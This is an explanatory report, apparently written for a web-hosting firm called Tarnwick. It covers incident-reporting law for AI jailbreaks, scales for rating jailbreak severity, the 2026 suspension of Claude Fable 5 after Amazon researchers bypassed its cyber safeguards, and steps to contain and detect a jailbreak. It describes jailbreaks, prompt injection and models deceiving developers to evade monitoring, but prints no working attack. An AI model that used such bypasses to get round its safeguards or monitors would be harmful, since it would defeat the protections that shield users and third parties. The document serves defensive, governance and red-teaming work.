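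The weakness must also be a vulnerability, which the regulation defines as a flaw that a "cyber threat" can exploit. EU law's definition of a cyber threat includes actions that harm people other than the system's users, so a jailbreak that helps someone attack a website could qualify.

Finally, there must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. The researcher's tests don't meet this condition, because the regulation's recitals exempt flaws found through good-faith testing. The break-in might meet it, but a lawyer could object that the customer had permission to use the assistant and merely misused its answers. Prompt injection fits the condition better. If someone hid instructions in a web page and made the plug-in alter another customer's code, the attacker would have taken control of somebody else's product. Until regulators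 or courts settle the question, a company that ships an assistant inside downloadable software would be wise to prepare for the 24-hour deadline.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) was the model for much of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws require "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident". None of them requires reports from a company like Tarnwick that only rents a model.

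| Law | In force | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |

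The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the Illinois date from BillTrack50. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, each law requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Only this last kind of incident can occur without harm, and it concerns the model's behaviour rather than a user's jailbreak.

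A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The break-in is far too small to qualify. It also fails because the definition covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a person used the assistant's advice to plan and direct an attack that caused $2 billion of damage, the developer apparently wouldn't have to report it. That condition doesn't apply to expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, so a jailbreak that led to a mass poisoning could be reportable.

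Legislators considered broader definitions. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording might have covered a serious break before anyone misused it, but the final Act repealed and replaced it. In California, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a State Assembly analysis. Narrower definitions save officials from sorting through many jailbreak reports, but officials then hear about a weakness only after it has hurt someone.

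The state laws do give deployers a little help before an incident. A developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including a way to contact the developer. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit. The auditors will check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, so Tarnwick may learn from the published copy whether its vendor handles incidents as promised.

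These laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 members of Congress released a bipartisan discussion draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury.

### The federal vulnerability clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It told the Treasury and other agencies to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, check the findings, and help distribute patches in order of priority. The government launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) announced that it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industries.

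The order is meant to promote the use of advanced AI to help defenders find and repair flaws in ordinary software. It doesn't mention jailbreaks, and GOLD EAGLE isn't a clearinghouse for broken AI safeguards, despite its name. If the customer in the break-in had used an unknown flaw in a shopping plug-in, GOLD EAGLE would be a sensible place to report that flaw, but not the rewording method that got the assistant to help him.

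Participation is also voluntary, so neither Tarnwick nor its developer has to report anything. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* found that the announcement named no company partners and described no way to enrol, so a company would have struggled to join at launch anyway.

### The two cases compared

Tarnwick's clearest duty after the break-in comes from data-protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hosting company must tell a customer without undue delay once it learns of a breach of personal data it holds for them. The shop then normally has 72 hours to notify its data-protection authority, and must also tell the shoppers if the theft puts them at high risk. These duties apply whether or not the thief used the assistant.

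| Law | Published jailbreak, no known harm | Break-in at the rival's shop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | No incident report; perhaps an updated risk report to the AI Office if the jailbreak is grave enough | The developer reports to the AI Office if the harm counts as serious, probably within 5 or 15 days of learning of it |
| AI Act, Article 53 | The developer arguably has to update its documentation for customers, with no deadline | The same |
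| AI Act, high-risk duties | None, because the assistant isn't high-risk | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None | None for a website; arguable for a downloadable product, with notice to authorities within 24 hours and to affected users |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | None | None, because a person directed the attack and the damage is too small |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | None; anyone may report a software flaw voluntarily |
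| GDPR | None | Tarnwick tells the shop, which normally notifies its authority within 72 hours |

### Notice to regulators and notice to customers

A report to a regulator seldom reaches the companies that use the model. All three states exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws. Officials may share these incident reports with other parts of government, and must publish annual reports that contain only anonymised totals. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Tarnwick could learn from one that developers had reported four incidents, but not whether any involved the model it rents.

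There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An incident report may describe a weakness that still exists, and a developer that expected its report to become public might write as little as possible. But the state laws don't forbid a developer from warning its customers at the same time, and a warning doesn't need the details that make the report sensitive.

All three states must let members of the public, including Tarnwick, report critical safety incidents, although officials may choose not to review those reports. After the break-in, Tarnwick would do better to write to its model's developer, which can investigate the model and may then have its own duty to report to the AI Office.

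### What a contract can add

A contract can require notice of the published jailbreak, which none of these laws clearly does. Tarnwick might propose this clause:

> The vendor will telephone the customer's security contact within 24 hours of having reason to believe that a single method defeats a safeguard on several unrelated kinds of forbidden request, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The vendor will name the safeguard and the affected model versions, estimate how often the method works, and list any features the customer can restrict, but need not disclose the method.

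The clause's notice period starts when the vendor has a reasonable belief, as in the New York and Illinois laws, so the vendor can't wait until its investigation is finished. The clause excludes missed cases and narrow bypasses, because a vendor that had to telephone about every successful jailbreak would never agree to it, and Tarnwick would soon stop answering the calls. The parties could still disagree about what "several" means, so they could specify a test, such as answers to more than half of 20 requests on at least five subjects.

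Tarnwick should also ask for permission to pass the warning to its own customers, since an ordinary confidentiality clause might forbid it. It needs the right to switch off affected features without paying for them, and a second notice when the vendor has a fix. In return, it could promise to report, within the same 24 hours, any break it finds in its logs. That would solve the problem in the break-in, where the developer might otherwise never learn that it had something to report.

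A vendor bound by the clause could still fail to notice a break, and a customer that never learns of a break can't complain that the vendor didn't call. Even if Tarnwick could prove that the vendor had known, standard terms often cap compensation at a few months' fees. If the vendor refuses the full clause, Tarnwick could ask it to call on the same day it tells any regulator about an incident involving the rented model. This would take the vendor very little effort, but Tarnwick still wouldn't hear about a jailbreak until someone had used it to do serious harm.

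## Judging whether a reported break is severe

Notification laws don't help Tarnwick decide how worried to be about a jailbreak that nobody has misused. People with far more information than Tarnwick also disagree about how severe a jailbreak is. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to a leading AI model because of a jailbreak that the model's developer considered minor.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

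Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the best human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it for defence. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. When Fable 5's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at release that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, even though its underlying model was far stronger.

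Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and on 12 June, three days after the release, imposed export controls on both models. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

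Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained the new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms. On 26 June the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

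On 30 June, Anthropic announced that customers could use Fable 5 again from the next day through its website, apps and programming platform. Until 7 July, customers on most subscription plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after that they would need usage credits. Anthropic gave no date for companies that rented the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but promised to restore their access "as quickly as possible". It also said that users would see a notice whenever Fable 5 blocked a request and Opus 4.8 took over. The announcement included the share of attempts that the new classifier blocks but not the share that the old one had missed, so customers couldn't work out how exposed they had been before the suspension.

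### The dispute over Amazon's finding

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. When it tested weaker models, many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

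This is relevant evidence, but Anthropic's announcement leaves out how many attempts each model needed and how many false vulnerabilities each one reported along with the real ones. A flaw is also much easier to find when the tester already knows which code contains it, so a weaker model might match Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities Amazon had already found but miss most new ones.

The exploit demonstration also fits poorly with Anthropic's own rules. In a second post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

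- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and exploit development, are ordinary work for security professionals but dangerous in the wrong hands.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

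Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the first two groups. Finding the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report would be a low-risk use if other models could find them too. But writing code to exploit one is arguably exploit development, which belongs in the high-risk group no matter how many other models can do it. So the classifiers may have missed something they were built to block, even if the result was useless to an attacker.

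Outside commentators mostly agreed with Anthropic. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted an argument that the prompts "worked because they were defensive requests", and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. He added that officials without technical training seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine also called the jailbreak "minor" at most, but acknowledged that it knew very little about the specifics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more concerned about limited jailbreaks in general, which they consider dangerous when they unlock help in a high-risk field such as cybersecurity.

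Officials may have reacted so strongly because they feared the underlying model. Techzine repeats a claim that the US National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5 from having the same ability, so an official who believed the claim could reasonably worry about any way around them, regardless of what it had produced so far. On the published evidence, Anthropic is probably right that Amazon's examples would have helped attackers very little. But that evidence doesn't rule out that someone could have extended the technique to make Fable 5 do what otherwise only Mythos 5 could.

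Within weeks, Anthropic allowed more of this behaviour. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone may use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic explains that this supports defensive work, and that Opus 5 is substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the vulnerabilities it finds. A deployer that upgraded from Fable 5 to Opus 5 might therefore see the new model freely do something that counted as a jailbreak in the old one.

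### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The parties had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting one with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In early July it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

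An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. The first is capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already provide. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and the jailbreak either produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up real experts. It scores lower if many of its outputs are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0.

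Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth but is still scored on the other factors. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and skill with language models an attacker who knows the technique would need to turn it into a working attack. Capability gain already covers hacking skill. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets zero.

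Adding the four scores gives a provisional level. The assessor may raise it but may not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the weakness soon.
- The jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another unfixed one.

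A developer may not lower a severity level after adding up the scores, but the developer still chooses the scores, and a zero for capability gain ends the process before they are added. The draft doesn't make clear whether an assessor may raise the level of a finding that stopped at zero. This is a serious gap for breaks, because a break often has no quick fix and could deserve a higher level for that reason alone.

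Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in very widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same today rates CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two more of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields an example found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

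Anthropic's announcements give no CJS level for Amazon's finding. If every weaker model really could do the same, the finding would be CJS-0, the lowest level, even though every customer lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. Like Anthropic's scale, the framework covers cyberattacks and has four scores, but each runs from 0 to 3.

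| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as well with existing models or tools | The jailbroken model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
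| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. For example, getting a model to help flood a website with traffic scores zero for capability gain if the attacker could buy an equally good attack on the black market. It would score higher if the model's help produced a better attack than the ones for sale.

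The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still do harm, and that the company should deal with it through its usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. A deployer could easily miss this if its vendor passes on the number without the explanation.

### 0DIN's JEF score

0DIN, which runs the jailbreak database, uses a different approach. Its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) rates a technique from 0 to 10 according to how widely and how thoroughly it defeats safeguards. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the calculation is

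JEF = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors that the technique affects, and *M* is the share of tested models. *R* is the share of subjects to which a user can adapt the technique, and is zero if it works on only one. *F*, for fidelity, is how much of the prohibited content the answers contain. A technique that affects several vendors counts for more than one that affects several models from one vendor.

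0DIN built the score to help people decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, as its *Quantifying the Unruly* explains. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven ways of scoring fidelity available by March, for subjects such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations. Each rates an answer from 0 to 100. The formula does not account for whether the attacker could have got the same content elsewhere.

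### One finding on three scales

Suppose the researcher who found the rewording method tries it on ten models from five vendors, and it works on seven models from four of them. She can adapt it to all three subjects she tests, and the answers contain on average 80% of the prohibited content. The JEF score is

10 × (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 8.45

Now suppose the answers explain how to find and exploit weaknesses in old website plug-ins, but free scanners and public tutorials offer the same help. Capability gain is zero, so the method is CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale and nobody scores the other axes. On the Forum's scale, it also gets zero for capability gain. It might get 3 for scope if it also produces malware, and a high score for ease of deployment because a novice can use it, but the zero would still lower the final rating.

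The method scores high on JEF because it defeats the safeguards of most of the vendors she tested, and low on the other two scales because an attacker gains little from defeating them. The JEF score is a good reason for Tarnwick to test the method against its own filter. The CJS score suggests that the answers alone won't turn many customers into hackers.

JEF can also give a low score to a jailbreak that Anthropic's scale could rate as severe. Imagine a jailbreak that works on one of the ten models and only reveals an unknown critical flaw in software that runs on millions of servers. With a fidelity of 90%, its JEF score is 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0 + 0.3 × 0.9), or 3.35. On Anthropic's scale, its breadth is zero, but its capability gain is high, and an assessor may raise the level because the output reveals such a serious flaw. A deployer that dealt with jailbreaks in order of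 JEF score would leave this one until last.

### Comparing a jailbreak with other tools

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both assume that a jailbreak is only as severe as the advantage it gives over other tools. This is reasonable because blocking help that any attacker can get from a free program inconveniences honest users and protects almost nobody. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that companies should weigh what their models do for defenders, because many cyber capabilities are useful for both attack and defence. Anthropic similarly reasons that if many models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

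But the comparison changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, and in 2026 it changed very quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download. In one test, models had to develop complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs (12%) and Mythos in 56 (14%), a difference that chance could easily explain. In a harder test, which required taking full control of how a program runs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded.

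On the harder test, a jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos could do would have put an attacker six percentage points ahead of one using Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but only two points ahead of one using GLM-5.3. Most of the capability gain would have disappeared without anyone repairing the safeguard or making the jailbreak harder to use. A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore fall while the risk of attack rises, because attackers have a second powerful model to choose from.

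The two ends of the Forum's scale for capability gain, as Tom's Hardware reports them, could also conflict in this case. A jailbreak that fully unlocks a Mythos-class model scores 3 because it makes the model as capable as it would be without safeguards. But the same jailbreak scores close to 0 if attackers can get nearly the same capability from a downloadable model. The Forum could fix this before the final version by comparing with other available tools at both ends of the scale.

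Assessors also have to decide who can use the other tools. Tom's Hardware reports that running a copy of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards requires enormous computing power. A criminal group might pay for that, but Tarnwick's imagined attacker, a novice with a free weekend, would not. An assistant that he already uses and that answers in plain language could help him a lot, even if a professional would learn nothing from it. Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, so a jailbreak that turns many novices into mediocre attackers will score lower on that measure than Tarnwick might like.

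Severity is also harder to judge when every vendor shares the weakness. If the rewording method works on five equally capable models, each developer can truthfully say that an attacker could get the same help from the other four. All five could then record a capability gain of zero, and none would have an urgent reason to fix the weakness. To avoid this, an assessor should compare the jailbroken model only with tools that don't need the same jailbreak. Neither scale clearly requires this.

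FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) supports part of the case for comparing models. FAR.AI argues in the subtitle that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model", and it estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models. A rational attacker would choose whichever capable model was cheapest to jailbreak, so strengthening the best-protected model might not prevent many attacks. The argument is weaker for Tarnwick because its customers use the model in its support window, which can see and edit their websites, rather than choosing among four.

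The jailbreak also disproved an assumption, even if it scores zero for capability gain. Tarnwick's register claimed that the model would recognise a harmful request however the customer worded it, and that is false even if the answers are useless. The vendor may replace the model next month with one that gives much better answers, and an attacker could then gain something if the refusals fail in the same way. Tarnwick should therefore record separately whether the assumption failed and how much harm the failure could do today.

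### Developers who grade themselves

A developer that rates a jailbreak of its own model now has to worry about a possible government order as well as the bounty and its reputation with customers. It also controls the measurement of capability gain, because it picks the comparison tools, runs the comparison and decides whether the difference matters. Anthropic did all of this for Amazon's finding. By Anthropic's account, the government's testers, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement is some outside support for the safeguards, but not for the claim that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration.

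A developer's tests of competitors can also affect its own severity ratings. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a Chinese competitor is dangerous, and evidence that GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos would also lower the severity of any future jailbreak of Anthropic's own models. The results may still be right, and CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3 in late September, according to Tom's Hardware. Even so, a deployer should give more weight to a comparison that someone other than the rated company has repeated.

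The common scale may not be very independent either. Tom's Hardware found the Forum's framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's July draft and noted that Anthropic helped found the Forum. It had no confirmation that Anthropic had worked on the framework.

Deployers should also watch for statements that are true but don't rule out serious breaks. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. On the CJS scale, that would be compatible with any number of jailbreaks rated "high", or with one that defeats the safeguards completely but scores low because a rival's model is just as capable.

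Tarnwick can interpret a rating better if it asks its vendor for the separate scores, the date, the tools that the assessor used for comparison, and the number of attempts each tool had. An overall "low" could mean that the jailbreak is useless, or that it is powerful but only one person knows about it. In the second case, the rating could rise within hours if that person posts the jailbreak online.

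### Adjusting a rating to one deployment

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that Anthropic explicitly modelled the CJS draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The same flaw can matter more to one organisation than to another, so CVSS has a base score that is the same for everyone and further measures that each organisation uses to adjust the score to its own systems. The CJS draft has no such measures, so deployers have to make the adjustment on their own.

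Tarnwick might start by finding out exactly which model version the vendor rated and whether its own assistant uses the same version and classifiers. If it rented Fable 5, it would also need to know when Opus 4.8 takes over, because a jailbreak that makes the classifiers miss a request gets an answer from Fable 5, the stronger model. An alarming report may not matter to every company. For example, a critical jailbreak of Mythos 5 has little bearing on a company that uses an older model only to answer questions about invoices.

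Connected tools usually make the biggest difference to severity. Kumari cites Microsoft's view that a jailbreak's consequences depend on what the defeated safeguards were meant to prevent. An attacker who jailbreaks an assistant that only writes text still has to carry out the attack himself, but an assistant that can edit files may do it for him. Suppose Tarnwick's engineers had given code repair a single account that could edit every website on the same server. A customer who got past the refusals might then make the assistant alter a competitor's shop. No public tutorial or downloadable model could give him that access, so the capability gain would be large even though the vendor scored it as zero.

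Tarnwick also has to consider who can use the assistant. Anonymous visitors are more likely to experiment than customers who have paid with a company card and have a contract to lose. The US government drew a similar distinction in June, when it approved the less protected Mythos 5 for selected American organisations four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. The number of users also matters, because someone will try a hard-to-find technique on a busy public chatbot sooner than on a tool for six employees.

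Severity also depends on what data the assistant can read. A customer gains little from seeing their own invoices, but website files often contain database passwords, and a database may hold the names and addresses of thousands of shoppers. Tarnwick should count everything the assistant can open, including files it has never needed for a repair.

Here is how Tarnwick might rate the rewording method for its two features, after the vendor has called it "informational".

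| | Billing answers | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | None; the assistant writes text | Edits files through an account that can reach every site on the server |
| Users | Anyone who opens the help page | Paying customers |
| Data | The customer's own invoices | Website files, some with database passwords |
| What an attacker gains | Advice that is already in public tutorials | Access to other customers' websites |
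| Tarnwick's rating | Low | Critical |

That is why Tarnwick could reasonably leave the billing answers running after the researcher's report, even though the method works there too.

Tarnwick can check the rating for code repair by roughly estimating how often attacks would succeed. Suppose two customers a week, or about nine a month, ask for help attacking someone else's website. Under the original argument, at most 0.5% of them would succeed, or about one every two years. If they all learn the rewording method, 87% will succeed, or nearly eight a month. The vendor's rating doesn't reflect this change because it measures how useful each answer is, not how many customers will get one.

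Some information will be missing on the first day. Tarnwick may not know whether the account can reach every site, or whether the researcher has told anyone else. It should assume the worse answer until somebody has checked, because people tend to treat an unanswered question as good news. It should also write down who will check and by when.

Tarnwick should date its own rating, as it would ask the vendor to date the general one. It should rate the method again if the vendor changes the model, if an engineer connects a new tool, or if the prompt becomes public. It can also lower the rating when the risk falls. For example, if an engineer restricts code repair to the website of the customer who is asking, and a test confirms that the restriction works, the method no longer gives access to other customers' websites.

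## Limiting harm and repairing the safeguard

Tarnwick has rated the rewording method as critical for code repair, and the developer may need weeks to fix the refusals. Until then, Tarnwick has to limit what customers can do with the method. It can do a lot of this alone because it controls the assistant's tools, its customers' accounts and its own filter. But only the developer can retrain the model, the probe and the developer's classifier, or check whether people are using the method on other companies' assistants.

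### The first hours

Tarnwick can check the report within minutes by sending the assistant a few of the researcher's requests. If it answers most of them, Tarnwick should switch off code repair without waiting for a fuller test, because a customer might alter someone else's shop during the wait if the report is accurate. If the report turns out to be exaggerated, staff will have done a day's repairs by hand.

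Developers act this fast only in the worst cases. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers were using to devastate banks or power grids. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A break-in at a small online shop falls far below the most severe class, so Tarnwick can't count on its developer to act the same day.

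The table lists the main measures. Its figures are invented and assume that 1,500 of Tarnwick's 20,000 weekly conversations are code repairs and that a person needs five minutes to check each one.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it stops | What it costs | When to lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off code repair | Tarnwick | Edits to any website, though not harmful advice | Staff do 1,500 repairs a week by hand, or customers wait | When the repair account can reach only the asking customer's site |
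| Restrict the repair account to one site | Tarnwick | Edits to other customers' sites, however the attacker words the request | A few days of engineering | Never |
| Suspend suspicious customers | Tarnwick | Further attempts by people it has caught | Some honest customers lose access | When staff have read the conversation and found it harmless |
| Lower the rate limit | Tarnwick | Attacks that need many attempts | Delays for customers with long problems | When a filter blocks the method again |
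| Have a person approve every edit | Tarnwick | Harmful edits that the reviewer recognises | About 125 staff hours a week | When other evidence shows that the edits are safe |
| Switch to another model | Tarnwick | The method, if the new model resists it | New tests, new faults and out-of-date evidence in the register | When the old model passes fresh tests |
| Update the developer's classifier | Developer | The reported method and close variants | More false alarms for every customer | In stages, as the classifier improves |
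| Retrain the model or probe | Developer | Possibly a wider class of attacks | Weeks of work, and changes in the model's behaviour | When a better version replaces it |

Restricting the repair account is the best of these measures because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Tech Digest reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises organisations to focus on reducing the impact of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly advises people who use its browser agent, which can click and type on websites for them, to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, read its confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions.

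A lower rate limit would do almost nothing to stop the rewording method, which works 87% of the time, so most attackers would succeed on the first try. Rate limits help more against attacks that rarely work. An attack that works 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average, which would take about five days at a limit of ten requests a day.

Before switching models, Tarnwick should test the new one with the researcher's requests, because it may share the weakness. Tarnwick could also send only suspicious requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's classifiers block something. The weaker model may be just as easy to fool, but its answers are less useful to an attacker.

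Tarnwick should tell customers what it restricts. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic originally hid from users some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with AI development, but after complaints it apologised and made them visible. A customer who gets bad answers without knowing that code repair is off may keep trying and break the shop further, instead of asking a person for help.

### Searching the logs

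Tarnwick also needs to know whether anyone used the method before the researcher reported it. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, it loses another day of evidence each day it waits, so an engineer should pause the deletion before doing anything else with the logs.

Tarnwick should search for damage first. It can list every edit the assistant made to a site that the customer making the request didn't own. This finds the worst outcome no matter how the attacker worded the request. It will miss attacks that customers carried out themselves with the assistant's advice.

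To find those customers, staff have to search the conversations. With real examples of the method, they can measure how closely each stored prompt resembles one and then read the answers to the closest matches. They can also check old conversations with a more capable classifier that is too slow to run while customers wait. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes this kind of offline monitoring as a way to find jailbreaks that people are already using. Thirty days of logs hold about 86,000 conversations, so a search that wrongly flags 0.5% of them would give staff about 430 to read.

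An empty result means little until someone has tested the search. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring on traffic from its bounty programme, where participants try to get past its defences. Tarnwick could have an engineer write 40 new requests using the method and hide them in a copy of the logs. If the search finds 30, it catches about 75% of such requests, and the chance of it missing both of two separate uses is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The real chance is probably higher, because a stranger's version of the method will resemble the examples less than a colleague's does.

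Privacy law limits how widely staff may search support conversations, which contain names, invoices and sometimes passwords. The GDPR lets a company process personal data to protect its systems, but only as far as necessary and proportionate. Tarnwick should therefore let two named employees run the search, have them open only the matches, and keep only those matches past the normal deletion date. If the developer wants examples, Tarnwick can send the prompts with customers' details removed.

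Some deployers will have no conversations to search because they chose a "zero data retention" plan, under which the vendor stores none. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that stores the data its safeguards need in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic says this gives customers the same privacy as zero retention while preventing misuse. It planned to introduce the system in phases from later that autumn, and eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until then. A deployer with zero retention should keep its own logs or accept that it may never learn who used an attack before it became public.

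### Rapid response

In the days after a report, a developer or deployer can update a classifier from a few observed examples of the new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed this as an alternative to building a defence that never fails, which nobody had managed to do. Their method has four steps:

1. The defender notices at least one successful attack.
2. A language model summarises how the example works and writes imitations of it that ask for other harmful things, up to 1,000 for each kind of attack.
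3. Engineers mix the imitations with harmless prompts and retrain a guard, a small classifier that reads each prompt before the main model does.
4. They adjust the guard's threshold so that it refuses about as many prompts as before.

Peng and colleagues compared this with four other ways of using the imitations, on three models and six kinds of attack. Retraining the guard worked best. With one example of each attack to work from, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. Without the imitations, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average after retraining, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

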